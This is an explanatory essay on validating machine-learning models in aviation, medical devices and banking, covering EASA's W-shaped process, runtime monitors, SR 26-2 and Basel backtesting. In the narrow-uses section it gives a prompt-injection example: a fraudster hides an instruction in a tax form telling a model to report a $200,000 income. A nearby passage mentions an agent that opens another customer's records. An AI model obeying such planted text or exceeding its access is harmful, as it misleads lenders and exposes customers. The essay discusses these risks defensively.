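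EASA suggests this kind of division as one way to check whether a dataset is complete. It also asks developers to evaluate the model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters with five steps each form 15 pairs, which have only 375 combinations in total, and a few thousand images can easily cover them. But covering every pair can still leave most combinations of all six parameters untested.

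The last landing takes place in fog, which is outside the operational design domain (ODD). The network may still find the runway, but nobody has guaranteed its performance in these conditions. In the heaviest simulated fog, it made errors on 29% of images, compared with 20% of the original images.

The approach cone was also a poor guide to where the network worked. The results imply an error rate of about 22% outside the cone and 20% inside it. These rates are high partly because Dario and colleagues required the predicted box to match the true one closely. They tested the network only on synthetic images because it had been trained only on synthetic images, so its error rate with a real camera could be different.

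A system can perform worse even within its operational design domain (ODD) if the mix of conditions changes. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with many veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's W-shaped process joins two V's. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) describes how developers use the first V to design and train the model, and the second to reproduce it on the aircraft's computer.

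| Step | Main work | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Experts review whether the requirements and the ODD are correct and complete | Validation |
| Data management | Developers collect, label and divide the data, and check them against written data requirements | Verification |
| Training | Developers fit the model and compare versions on the validation set | Neither |
| Model verification | Developers test the trained model's performance, stability and robustness | Verification |
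| Implementation | Engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer and check the effect of each change | Verification |
| Integration | Engineers test the model on that computer, then with the real sensors | Verification |
| Review of data and learning | Reviewers confirm that the tests covered the ODD, and reassess the ODD itself | Both |
| Final requirements check | Engineers check every requirement in the complete system | Verification |

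EASA's name for the training step includes "learning process validation", where "validation" refers to the validation set. Most of the process is verification, so its value depends heavily on the early review of the operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving developers only limited guidance on defining the operational domain and the ODD, and on tracing one to the other.

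For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to have no data points in common with the training and validation sets. This rule is not strict enough for images, because two photographs of the same runway taken a second apart count as different data points. Dario and colleagues therefore put all the images of each runway in the same set.

One of EASA's hardest requirements is a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory, in which the gap is less than

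√((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the largest number of points that such models can label in every possible way. For the office classifier, *d* is 3 and *n* is 700, so with *δ* at 5% the gap is less than 17.5 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee for such a simple model. A network with a VC dimension of one million would need about 3.5 billion examples to get the gap below five points.

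EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests using a large test set to get a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. In practice, developers then need the test quantities described in the previous section.

In the second V, engineers have to show that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one that passed the tests. Valot and colleagues propose a way to do this without repeating every test. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the runway and must be accurate to within 10 metres on every test image. If the trained model's largest error is 8 metres, the version on the aircraft will also meet the requirement if its estimates stay within 2 metres of the trained model's. Valot and colleagues found that converted models could keep the required properties even with less precise arithmetic. However, the comparison covers only the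 test inputs, and an accurate copy repeats the original model's mistakes, as a Safety Net does.

EASA also limits which functions may use machine learning. In aviation, each component has an assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic down to D if the effects would be minor. Under the 2024 paper, EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled data only at levels C and D, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. A network that lands an aircraft without help would not qualify, but one that assists pilots who can see the runway might.

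### Status of the aviation rules

None of this is binding regulation yet, although EASA reported in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) calls its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal sets out detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act and covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

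In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering body, are jointly writing a more detailed industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE once aimed to publish the standard by June 30, 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of December 31, 2026, and still describes the document as a draft. The standard's new title refers to machine learning instead of AI in general. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning,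 are due in June 2027.

### Road vehicles and safety cases

Three documents cover many of the same topics for road vehicles. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or the sensors are inadequate for the situation. The Tempe crash is an example, because much of Uber's software worked as designed. Under the standard, developers should reduce the hazardous situations they know about and search for those they don't. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI components in vehicles, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) lists it among the field's emerging standards. UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. It calls for the developer to write a safety case and sets no pass mark for driving tests.

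A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its authors start with one main claim and break it down until evidence can support each part. For the runway detector, the main claim might be that it is safe enough as an aid to pilots landing in clear daylight. It could depend on these four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
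|---|---|---|
| The ODD matches the places and weather in which crews will use the detector | Expert review and flight records | Some airports have worn runway markings |
| The detector finds the runway often enough within the ODD | Tests on runways absent from the training data | The test images are clearer than real ones |
| The aircraft's computer reproduces the tested model | Comparison of the two models' outputs | The comparison leaves out some inputs |
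| Pilots can land safely when the detector fails | Trials with pilots in a simulator | Pilots come to trust the detector too much |

The argument gives the reasons why each piece of evidence supports its claim and why the four claims together are enough. This is useful because validation, verification and pilot trials test different things, so no amount of one can replace another. A perfect copy of the model does not help if half the airports have worn markings. The structure also makes it clear which claim fails. For example, a 20% error rate, like that of the detector in the 2026 study, would probably make the second claim fail.

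Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away signs that it isn't. She recommended that engineers try instead to show how the system could be unsafe. Critics of safety cases often cite the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had one. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

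Defenders reply that the Nimrod had a bad safety case, and that a good one makes weak reasoning easier to find. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and more practical. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend that authors record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and answer each of them. The last column of the table is a simple version of this.

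Neither side has much experimental evidence. Leveson is probably right about the incentive, since a company usually writes its safety case to get approval. Recording defeaters helps only if somebody is willing to look for serious ones, so the choice of reviewer may matter more than the format. The same concern applies to the safety cases AI developers write for their own models.

### Runtime monitors

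A safety case usually has to cover what happens when the system leaves its ODD or makes a mistake. One safeguard is a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system during use and rejects results it classifies as unreliable. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on the runway detector. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone. The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual values inside the network. The table gives the results as shares of all 2,212 test images.

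| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together rejected almost half of the errors, but also 39% of the correct results. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed errors equal to 8.2% of all images, so on ordinary images the combination was only a little better than chance. The monitor of internal values was the most selective, since about 38% of the images it rejected were errors.

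The monitor based on image properties was more useful when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With light random noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting nearly every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector failed on 39% of images and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those failures. Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

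Monitors also miss some conditions. The approach-cone monitor could not detect fog because the dataset had no weather data. A camera-based fog detector could fill this gap, but the National Academies point out that learned detectors make errors too. They add that networks tend to learn only the features needed for their training task, so an unfamiliar object can look like a familiar one.

Another method is to check whether several outputs agree. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) locates several points on the runway, estimates the uncertainty of each, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. It uses a check adapted from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. If one point is badly wrong, it will not fit with the others. But if the network identifies a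 parallel taxiway as the runway, all the points may fit together, and the check could miss the error.

### A simple controller as a fallback

Rejecting a result is useful only if the system has a safe fallback. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state the simple one could not recover from.

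Suppose a neural network flies a drone towards a wall at speed *v*. The simple controller can only brake, with deceleration *a*, and the switch takes *t* seconds. The drone then needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this is 12 metres. If the monitor always switches before the drone is that close, the drone will not hit the wall, whatever the network does. Engineers have to verify the braking program, the monitor and the formula, but not the network.

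The proof still assumes that the distance sensor works, that a tailwind does not weaken the braking, and that a safe action is available. A drone can stop in the air and a car can usually pull over, but an airliner has to keep flying. If the runway detector fails, pilots can continue by eye or climb away and try again, but they would not accept a system whose false alarms often made them do this.

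When people are the fallback, engineers need to validate the human role too, as the Tempe crash showed. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Changes after approval

Approval normally applies to one version of a model. In its 2024 paper, EASA accepts only frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed after approval. Developers must keep records of the model, its data and the tools that processed them. EASA also expects them to look for drift, a gradual change in the conditions of use that makes the training data less relevant.

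Freezing a model keeps the test evidence relevant, but its operating conditions can still change. The National Academies argue that systems in open environments, where new kinds of objects keep appearing, need continuous data collection and retraining. If a new type of delivery robot appears on the pavement, a frozen pedestrian detector may never recognise it. But requiring full approval for every update could leave a known fault in use for months.

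The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. A plan has three parts:

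- A description of the modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

Suppose the manufacturer of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans wants to add support for a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify that change, where the new scans will come from, who will label them and how the manufacturer will keep the test scans separate. It would also set the pass mark, for example that the updated software must detect at least 92% of strokes on the new scanner and do no worse than before on the old ones. It should explain how hospitals will learn about the update and what happens if the new version fails. Extending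 the software from adults to children would normally fall outside such a plan and need a new submission.

The manufacturer has to fix the pass mark and the test method before seeing the results, or it could adjust them until the new version passes. A limit on the number of attempts matters too. Suppose each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

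1 − 0.95¹⁰

or about 40%. Using the same test set every time creates a further problem, because the developers can gradually tune the model to it. EASA makes a related point about the W-shaped process, where going back to improve a model after testing may mean that developers need a new test set.

The FDA's approach is more flexible than EASA's, since a plan can include updates that software makes automatically. But the regulator approves a procedure without seeing the models it will produce. This is reasonable for a new scanner, where the manufacturer can define a good result in advance. It is much less suitable for changes whose effects are hard to predict, because the plan's tests cover only the problems the manufacturer anticipated.

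## How banks validate models

Large banks use models to grant loans, price securities, detect fraud and decide how much money to hold against losses. They validate each model to find out whether it is good enough for its job. Bank supervisors usually let the bank decide whether to approve a model and examine how the bank checks its models, whereas regulators approve an aircraft or a medical device before anyone uses it.

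### Wrong models and misused models

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, identified these two sources of risk in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the standard American guidance for fifteen years.

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance *p* that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and fits this formula to its past loans:

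ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4.5 + 0.04*d* + 1.1*m*

Here *d* is the percentage of income that the applicant already spends on debts, and *m* is the number of payments missed in the past two years. Someone who spends 25% of income on debts and has missed no payments has a 2.9% chance of default. Someone who spends 45% and has missed one payment has a 16.8% chance. The bank lends when *p* is below 8%, so an applicant with no missed payments can spend up to 51% of income on debts and still qualify. One missed payment lowers that limit to 24%.

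The model is wrong if a programmer types 0.4 instead of 0.04, which gives the low-risk applicant a 99.6% chance of default. It is also wrong if the statisticians left out an important factor, such as whether the applicant has a steady job. The bank misuses the model if it applies the formula to restaurants that want business loans. The bank can also misuse the model unintentionally, as customers and markets change to conditions the designers never considered.

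These two sources of model risk do not match Boehm's two questions. The typing error means that the bank did not build the model right. The missing job information and the restaurant loans both mean that the bank has the wrong model for the purpose, although the guidance would count the missing information as an error and the restaurant loans as misuse.

### One loan model from inventory to use

The bank starts by entering the model in its inventory, which lists its models with their purposes, owners and known limits. Reviewers don't answer either of Boehm's questions at this step, but they can later compare the model with its written purpose. The inventory also helps the bank find models that depend on each other. Suppose the bank uses the formula's predictions both to approve personal loans and to decide how much to set aside for losses. It has $2 billion in these loans and loses half the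 value of each one that defaults. If the formula predicts an average default rate of 3%, the bank sets aside $30 million for the year's losses. If the true rate is 6%, it loses $60 million, so one error has led it to lend to the wrong people and set aside too little.

Next the bank rates the model's materiality, which depends on how much business it affects and how important its purpose is. A model that decides $2 billion of lending gets a high rating, while one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch gets a low one. The bank uses this rating, along with the model's complexity, assumptions and data, to decide how thorough the review should be, much as assurance levels are used in aviation.

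Reviewers then assess conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the model's design, assumptions, data choices and developmental testing. They mostly check whether the bank is building the right model. For example, if all the past loans date from 2015 to 2019, when American unemployment was falling, the formula was built without data from a recession. Reviewers also check whether the developers built it correctly, for example by recalculating the 2.9% independently. Reviewers should not have built the model themselves and should have the standing to get it changed. Supervisors call review by such people effective challenge.

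Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. Suppose the formula predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 loans and 450 borrowers default. The comparison is meant to test whether the model suits these borrowers, but a programming error could produce the same gap, so reviewers should check the calculation before they blame the design. How much the gap matters depends on what the bank uses the model for. If the formula still ranks applicants correctly by risk, the bank can keep the ranking and lower the 8% limit. The estimates would still be too low for deciding how much to set aside for losses.

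Once the model is in use, the bank continues verification by checking that the income data still arrive correctly and that nobody has altered the code. It continues validation by checking whether the model still suits its borrowers, since a new advertising campaign may have attracted a different kind. Supervisors also wanted banks to study overrides, the cases where staff ignore the model. Suppose loan officers override the model to approve 200 people whose average predicted chance of default is 12%. If only six default, instead of the expected 24 or so, the officers probably know something useful that the model leaves out.

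Finally, the bank sets limits on use, such as personal loans of up to $30,000 to people with at least two years of credit history. These limits resemble an operational design domain and address whether the model is the right one for each loan. Banks also commonly add a margin as a precaution, for example by raising every estimate by a quarter. According to the 2011 guidance, such margins may be less cautious than they look. Raising estimates by a quarter helps little if a recession triples the default rate.

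### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published guidance on model validation in 2000. On April 4, 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the broader *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. Bankers came to call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

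The three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main components of bank validation but changes who should use it, what it covers and how much force it has.

SR 11-7 applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to its size and its use of models. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They also dropped the instruction to review each model at least once a year, so the timing now depends on the model.

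The definition of a model is narrower too. It covers only a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. In 2011 the agencies had singled out spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk. The change is reasonable because a bank that reviews every spreadsheet has less time for the models that could ruin it. But if the bank replaced its formula with a rule to reject anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income, the rule would not count as a model, even though it could decide just as many loans and lose just as much money.

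SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. SR 11-7 was not a regulation either, but it told banks to make their policies consistent with "supervisory expectations". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but they have in effect given up some of their power to prevent serious failures.

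The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment. They said both are new and changing quickly. Other learned models, such as a neural network that predicts defaults, remain in scope. Banks must use their ordinary risk management to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. The objection is fair, but applying SR 11-7 unchanged would not have settled those concerns, because it covered only models with quantitative outputs.

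### Supervision of generative and agentic AI since April

The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. Supervisors meanwhile began asking banks directly, and in June PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that questions about AI had become part of routine examinations. By October, three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking whether banks used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026).

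State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own guide in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026), announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). After an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, rather than a system smarter than people. The framework covers sixteen areas, including testing, human oversight and outside suppliers. It sets no new expectations for banks, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

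The OCC's approach to rating risk is more useful than the definition in SR 26-2. The OCC suggests rating a system by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, regardless of the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. That agent could fall outside SR 26-2 for two reasons, because it follows fixed rules and because it is an agent.

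Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt how often and how independently they review a system when its answers vary or its supplier keeps updating it. The framework gives examiners reasonable topics to raise, but it doesn't set a test that a language model has to pass.

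### Rules in the UK and Canada

The UK and Canada have kept broader definitions. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main audience | Do they cover a language model that writes text? |
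|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US) | Replaced on April 17, 2026 | Banks of all sizes, in proportion | No, because the output must be quantitative |
| SR 26-2 (US) | In use, but not enforceable | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | No, because generative AI is out of scope |
| SS1/23 (UK) | In effect since May 17, 2024 | Banks with permission to calculate their required capital with their own models | Yes, because outputs can be qualitative |
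| E-23 (Canada) | Takes effect on May 1, 2027 | Federally regulated banks, insurers and other financial institutions | Yes, because the definition includes AI methods |

Suppose a bank operates in all three countries and uses a language model to summarise loan applications. Its British branch should already treat the summariser as a model if SS1/23 applies to it, its Canadian branch should do so from May 2027, and its American branch can choose whether to. Many international banks will probably apply one policy everywhere, since separate inventories for the same system would be awkward. A broad definition of a model means that someone has to try to check the summaries, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

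### Conceptual soundness without a theory

The loan formula is based on the theory that people with heavy debts have less room to absorb a loss of income, and that people who have missed payments before may do so again. A reviewer can confirm that both weights are positive, as the theory predicts, and judge whether their sizes are plausible.

Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a learned model that adds up the outputs of 1,000 small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions that the training program chose from 200 inputs. No person reasoned through each choice, so a reviewer cannot compare the design with a theory. SR 26-2 suggests that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating their theory.

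An interpretability measure estimates how much each input contributed to an output. A common one, the Shapley value, is the average effect of an input when the inputs are changed one at a time in every possible order. For example, the chance of default is 13.9 percentage points higher for the applicant with debts of 45% and one missed payment than for the one with debts of 25% and no missed payments. Changing the debts first adds 3.4 points, and the missed payment then adds 10.5. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 5.4 points and the debts add 8.5. Averaging the two orders attributes about 6 points to the debts and 8 to the missed payment.

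The same method, applied to the 1,000 trees, might show that the model relies heavily on the hour at which people apply. A reviewer would then ask whether the hour is a real sign of risk or an accident of the data, like the snow behind the bears. The measure cannot settle this, because it describes only how the model uses its inputs, not whether it should. It can also be misleading when inputs are closely related. If income and rent rise together, two reasonable versions of the method may assign them different levels of importance.

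Bank reviewers compare the model's outputs with those of a benchmark model, which is another model for the same task. (A benchmark for language models is a set of test questions.) The old formula would be an obvious choice. Suppose the two models make different lending decisions for 700 of 10,000 applicants, and most of the 700 are self-employed. The reviewers can then concentrate on how the new model treats self-employed people. Disagreement does not prove that the new model is wrong, since it may have found a pattern that the formula misses. Because both models learned from the same past loans and may share the same gaps, agreement is limited evidence too. The 2011 guidance warned against taking false comfort from a close match.

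In sensitivity tests, reviewers change a model's inputs and observe its output. Suppose raising an applicant's debts from 39% to 40% of income lowers the estimated chance of default from 6% to 4%, probably because a few borrowers near 40% happened to repay. This drop violates monotonicity, and the bank can retrain the trees with a rule that more debt never lowers the estimate. Reviewers should also change several inputs together, because the output may be reasonable when each input changes alone but not when two change at once. They can use extreme values to find where the model stops working.

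These methods are better at checking whether a model meets stated expectations than at showing that it is the right model. They show how the model behaves on the data and variations that reviewers try. A theory can give a reason to expect the model to keep working in untested conditions. For example, heavy debts make a borrower vulnerable in a recession as well as in a boom, but there is no similar reason to expect a link between default and the hour when someone applies for a loan to hold in both.

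Theories can also fail. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many mortgage models relied on the plausible assumption that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once. It therefore makes sense to accept a learned model for ordinary conditions based on evidence of how it behaves, and to restrict its use or add a simpler check when conditions differ from those in its data.

### Models from vendors

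Many banks buy models from vendors, who may refuse to share the code, the training data or the method. The agencies say the principles still apply to these models. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and monitor the model as it would its own. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the full text of SR 26-2, adds that a bank should document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its business.

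A bank that buys a credit score instead of building one can run the score on, say, 5,000 of its own old loans and see whether people with low scores defaulted more often. It can also test the score's sensitivity, without access to the code, by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their debts. It can use the old formula as a benchmark.

These outside tests can give decent evidence that the score is right for the bank's borrowers, but much weaker evidence that the vendor built it correctly. For example, a fault in the code that affects only applicants with foreign addresses will stay hidden if none of the 5,000 loans went to such an applicant. The comparison with old loans is also unreliable if the vendor trained the score on those loans, and the bank may be unable to find out whether it did. A contract can help by requiring the vendor to disclose its test results and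 announce updates, but a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

US regulators have also proposed new guidance on the risks from third parties, such as suppliers. It will replace their existing guidance once it is final, and they will take comments until December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Like SR 26-2, the new guidance will not be binding.

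### Language-model applications

Most banks that use a language model are in the same position as a vendor's customers, but have less evidence to judge the model by. The model can do thousands of tasks, and its developer usually reports its scores on public benchmarks. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue that a bank should never approve an application on these scores alone. They work at Prometeia, an Italian company that advises financial institutions, and draw on their experience of reviewing these systems. They want validation to cover the whole application, including the documents it searches, the software it can operate and the people who handle difficult cases.

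A bank might use an assistant to answer loan officers' questions about its lending policy. In a design called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages in the bank's documents and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. If the bank raised its minimum income for borrowers in March but the search program still retrieves February's policy, the assistant will give the wrong figure. The language model would have summarised the passage accurately, and no public benchmark could have revealed the fault.

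A simple calculation gives another reason to look at the whole application. Suppose the search finds the correct passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but always fails without the passage. The assistant is then right about 86% of the time. A better language model that answers 99% of those questions correctly would raise this to only 89%, while improving the search to 98% with the old model would raise it to 93%. A bank that compared only the language models' benchmark scores would miss the larger improvement.

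Payzun and colleagues divide the review into five areas:

- the data, including the documents that the application searches
- the design, such as the choice of language model and search method
- performance on the bank's own tasks
- governance, including human oversight and legal duties
- the computer systems, including their speed, security and behaviour when a supplier's service fails

The design review is similar to an assessment of conceptual soundness. It checks whether each component suits its task, and a small model may suit a simple task better than the most advanced one. Performance testing partly replaces outcomes analysis, but the bank first has to define a good answer. A loan either defaults or doesn't, whereas an answer about policy can be accurate, incomplete and badly worded at once. Payzun and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what counts as correct, unsafe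 or in need of a human, and reporting the worst failures as well as the averages.

Reviewers can find out why an answer was wrong by rerunning the question with one component's output corrected by hand. If the policy assistant answers correctly when given the right passage, the error came from the search. If it still answers incorrectly, the language model or its instructions need attention. This test is a practical substitute for reading the code and works even when the vendor withholds the model.

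Agents need more detailed checks because a correct final answer can hide a bad action. An agent might report the right account balance after opening another customer's records, and reviewers who saw only the answer would pass it. Reviewers need the trace, a log of each step the agent took, to check which tools it used, with what inputs and permissions, and whether it should have asked a person first. Payzun and colleagues hold that trace checks matter more as an agent gains more power to affect real systems.

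Banks also use language models to grade other models' answers, since experts cannot read tens of thousands of them. These automated judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, to the answer shown first and to answers from related models. Using several judges helps, but they can all make the same mistake. A bank can have experts grade a sample and check how often the judge's grades match theirs. The overall match rate can be misleading when most answers are safe. If experts find 50 unsafe answers in a sample and the judge misses 20 of them, the rate could still look excellent.

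The argument for reviewing the whole application is convincing. A benchmark tests a model on someone else's questions, so it cannot establish that an application meets a particular bank's needs. However, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* is a position paper without measurements. It gives no evidence that banks following its five areas have fewer failures, and it does not specify how many tests are enough. Tests of the base model are also still useful. A bank may test a few thousand of its own cases and miss a rare tendency, such as inventing sources, that a developer's wider tests can reveal. Payzun and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for an initial selection.

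### The case for narrow uses

Defenders of the existing method can reply that a bank only has to approve one use of a language model, not everything the model can do. Suppose a bank uses a model solely to copy an applicant's annual income from a tax form. The right answer is printed on the form, so the task has a clear specification. Reviewers can have people read 1,000 past forms and then count the model's errors.

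If the model misreads eight of the 1,000, its estimated error rate is 0.8%, or about 400 misread forms in 50,000 applications a year. If one misreading in ten changes a lending decision, the bank makes about 40 wrong decisions a year. It can compare each figure with the applicant's payslips and send mismatches to a person. If this check catches 90% of errors, whatever their size, it would leave about four wrong decisions a year. The bank can weigh that number against the cost of more checking, much as it would for the loan formula.

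The bank uses the model for a narrow task, but the model can also follow instructions unrelated to that task. A fraudster could hide a sentence in a tax form telling the model to report an income of $200,000, and the model might do so. The old loan formula is not vulnerable to this attack because it cannot process instructions. The 1,000 past forms probably do not contain such an attack, so the measured error rate does not show how well the model resists it. Reviewers have to test for it separately.

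Staff also tend to use a tool for more tasks over time. If it reads tax forms well, they may start pasting in business accounts or asking whether an applicant looks reliable. Supervisors described this misuse in 2011, and a general-purpose model makes it easier because it usually gives a fluent answer to any question.

Ordinary software can prevent much of this. It can accept only tax forms, reject any output that is not a number, and confirm that the number appears in the right box. It can also deny the model access to payments and other records. An engineer can verify these restrictions without understanding the language model, as with the 16°C limit on the office heating. They would stop most hidden instructions from doing serious harm, but they would not catch a forged figure in the income box, which would fool a human reader too.

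The case for narrow uses is therefore strong when people can check whether the answers are right and software enforces the limits. It is much weaker for a customer-service agent that can discuss any product and change account details, because reviewers cannot list all its tasks or define a correct response to each. Approval also applies only to a single application, since a bank learns almost nothing about how a model would handle a complaint from testing it on tax forms.

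## Backtesting and monitoring for change

Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with actual results, is the most direct way for a bank to find out whether an approved model still works. Bankers call it backtesting when it covers a long run of past predictions. Backtesting works especially well for trading losses, because a bank finds out within a day whether each prediction was right.

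### The Basel backtest

A bank that trades shares and bonds estimates each evening how much it might lose the next day. If this estimate, called value at risk (VaR), is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on only about 1% of trading days.

Supervisors let some banks use these estimates to calculate their required capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, so they have a reason to set the limit too low. To discourage this, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). Every quarter, a bank counts how many times its daily loss exceeded the limit in the last 250 trading days (about a year). These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model produces 2.5 of them on average.

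Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, where supervisors see no sign of a problem. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the bank usually has to hold more capital unless it can show the model is sound. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where supervisors presume it is faulty.

If each day has the same chance *p* of an exception and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

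C(250, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for each zone gives the probabilities below, which follow the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True chance of an exception each day | Green (0 to 4) | Yellow (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
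| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

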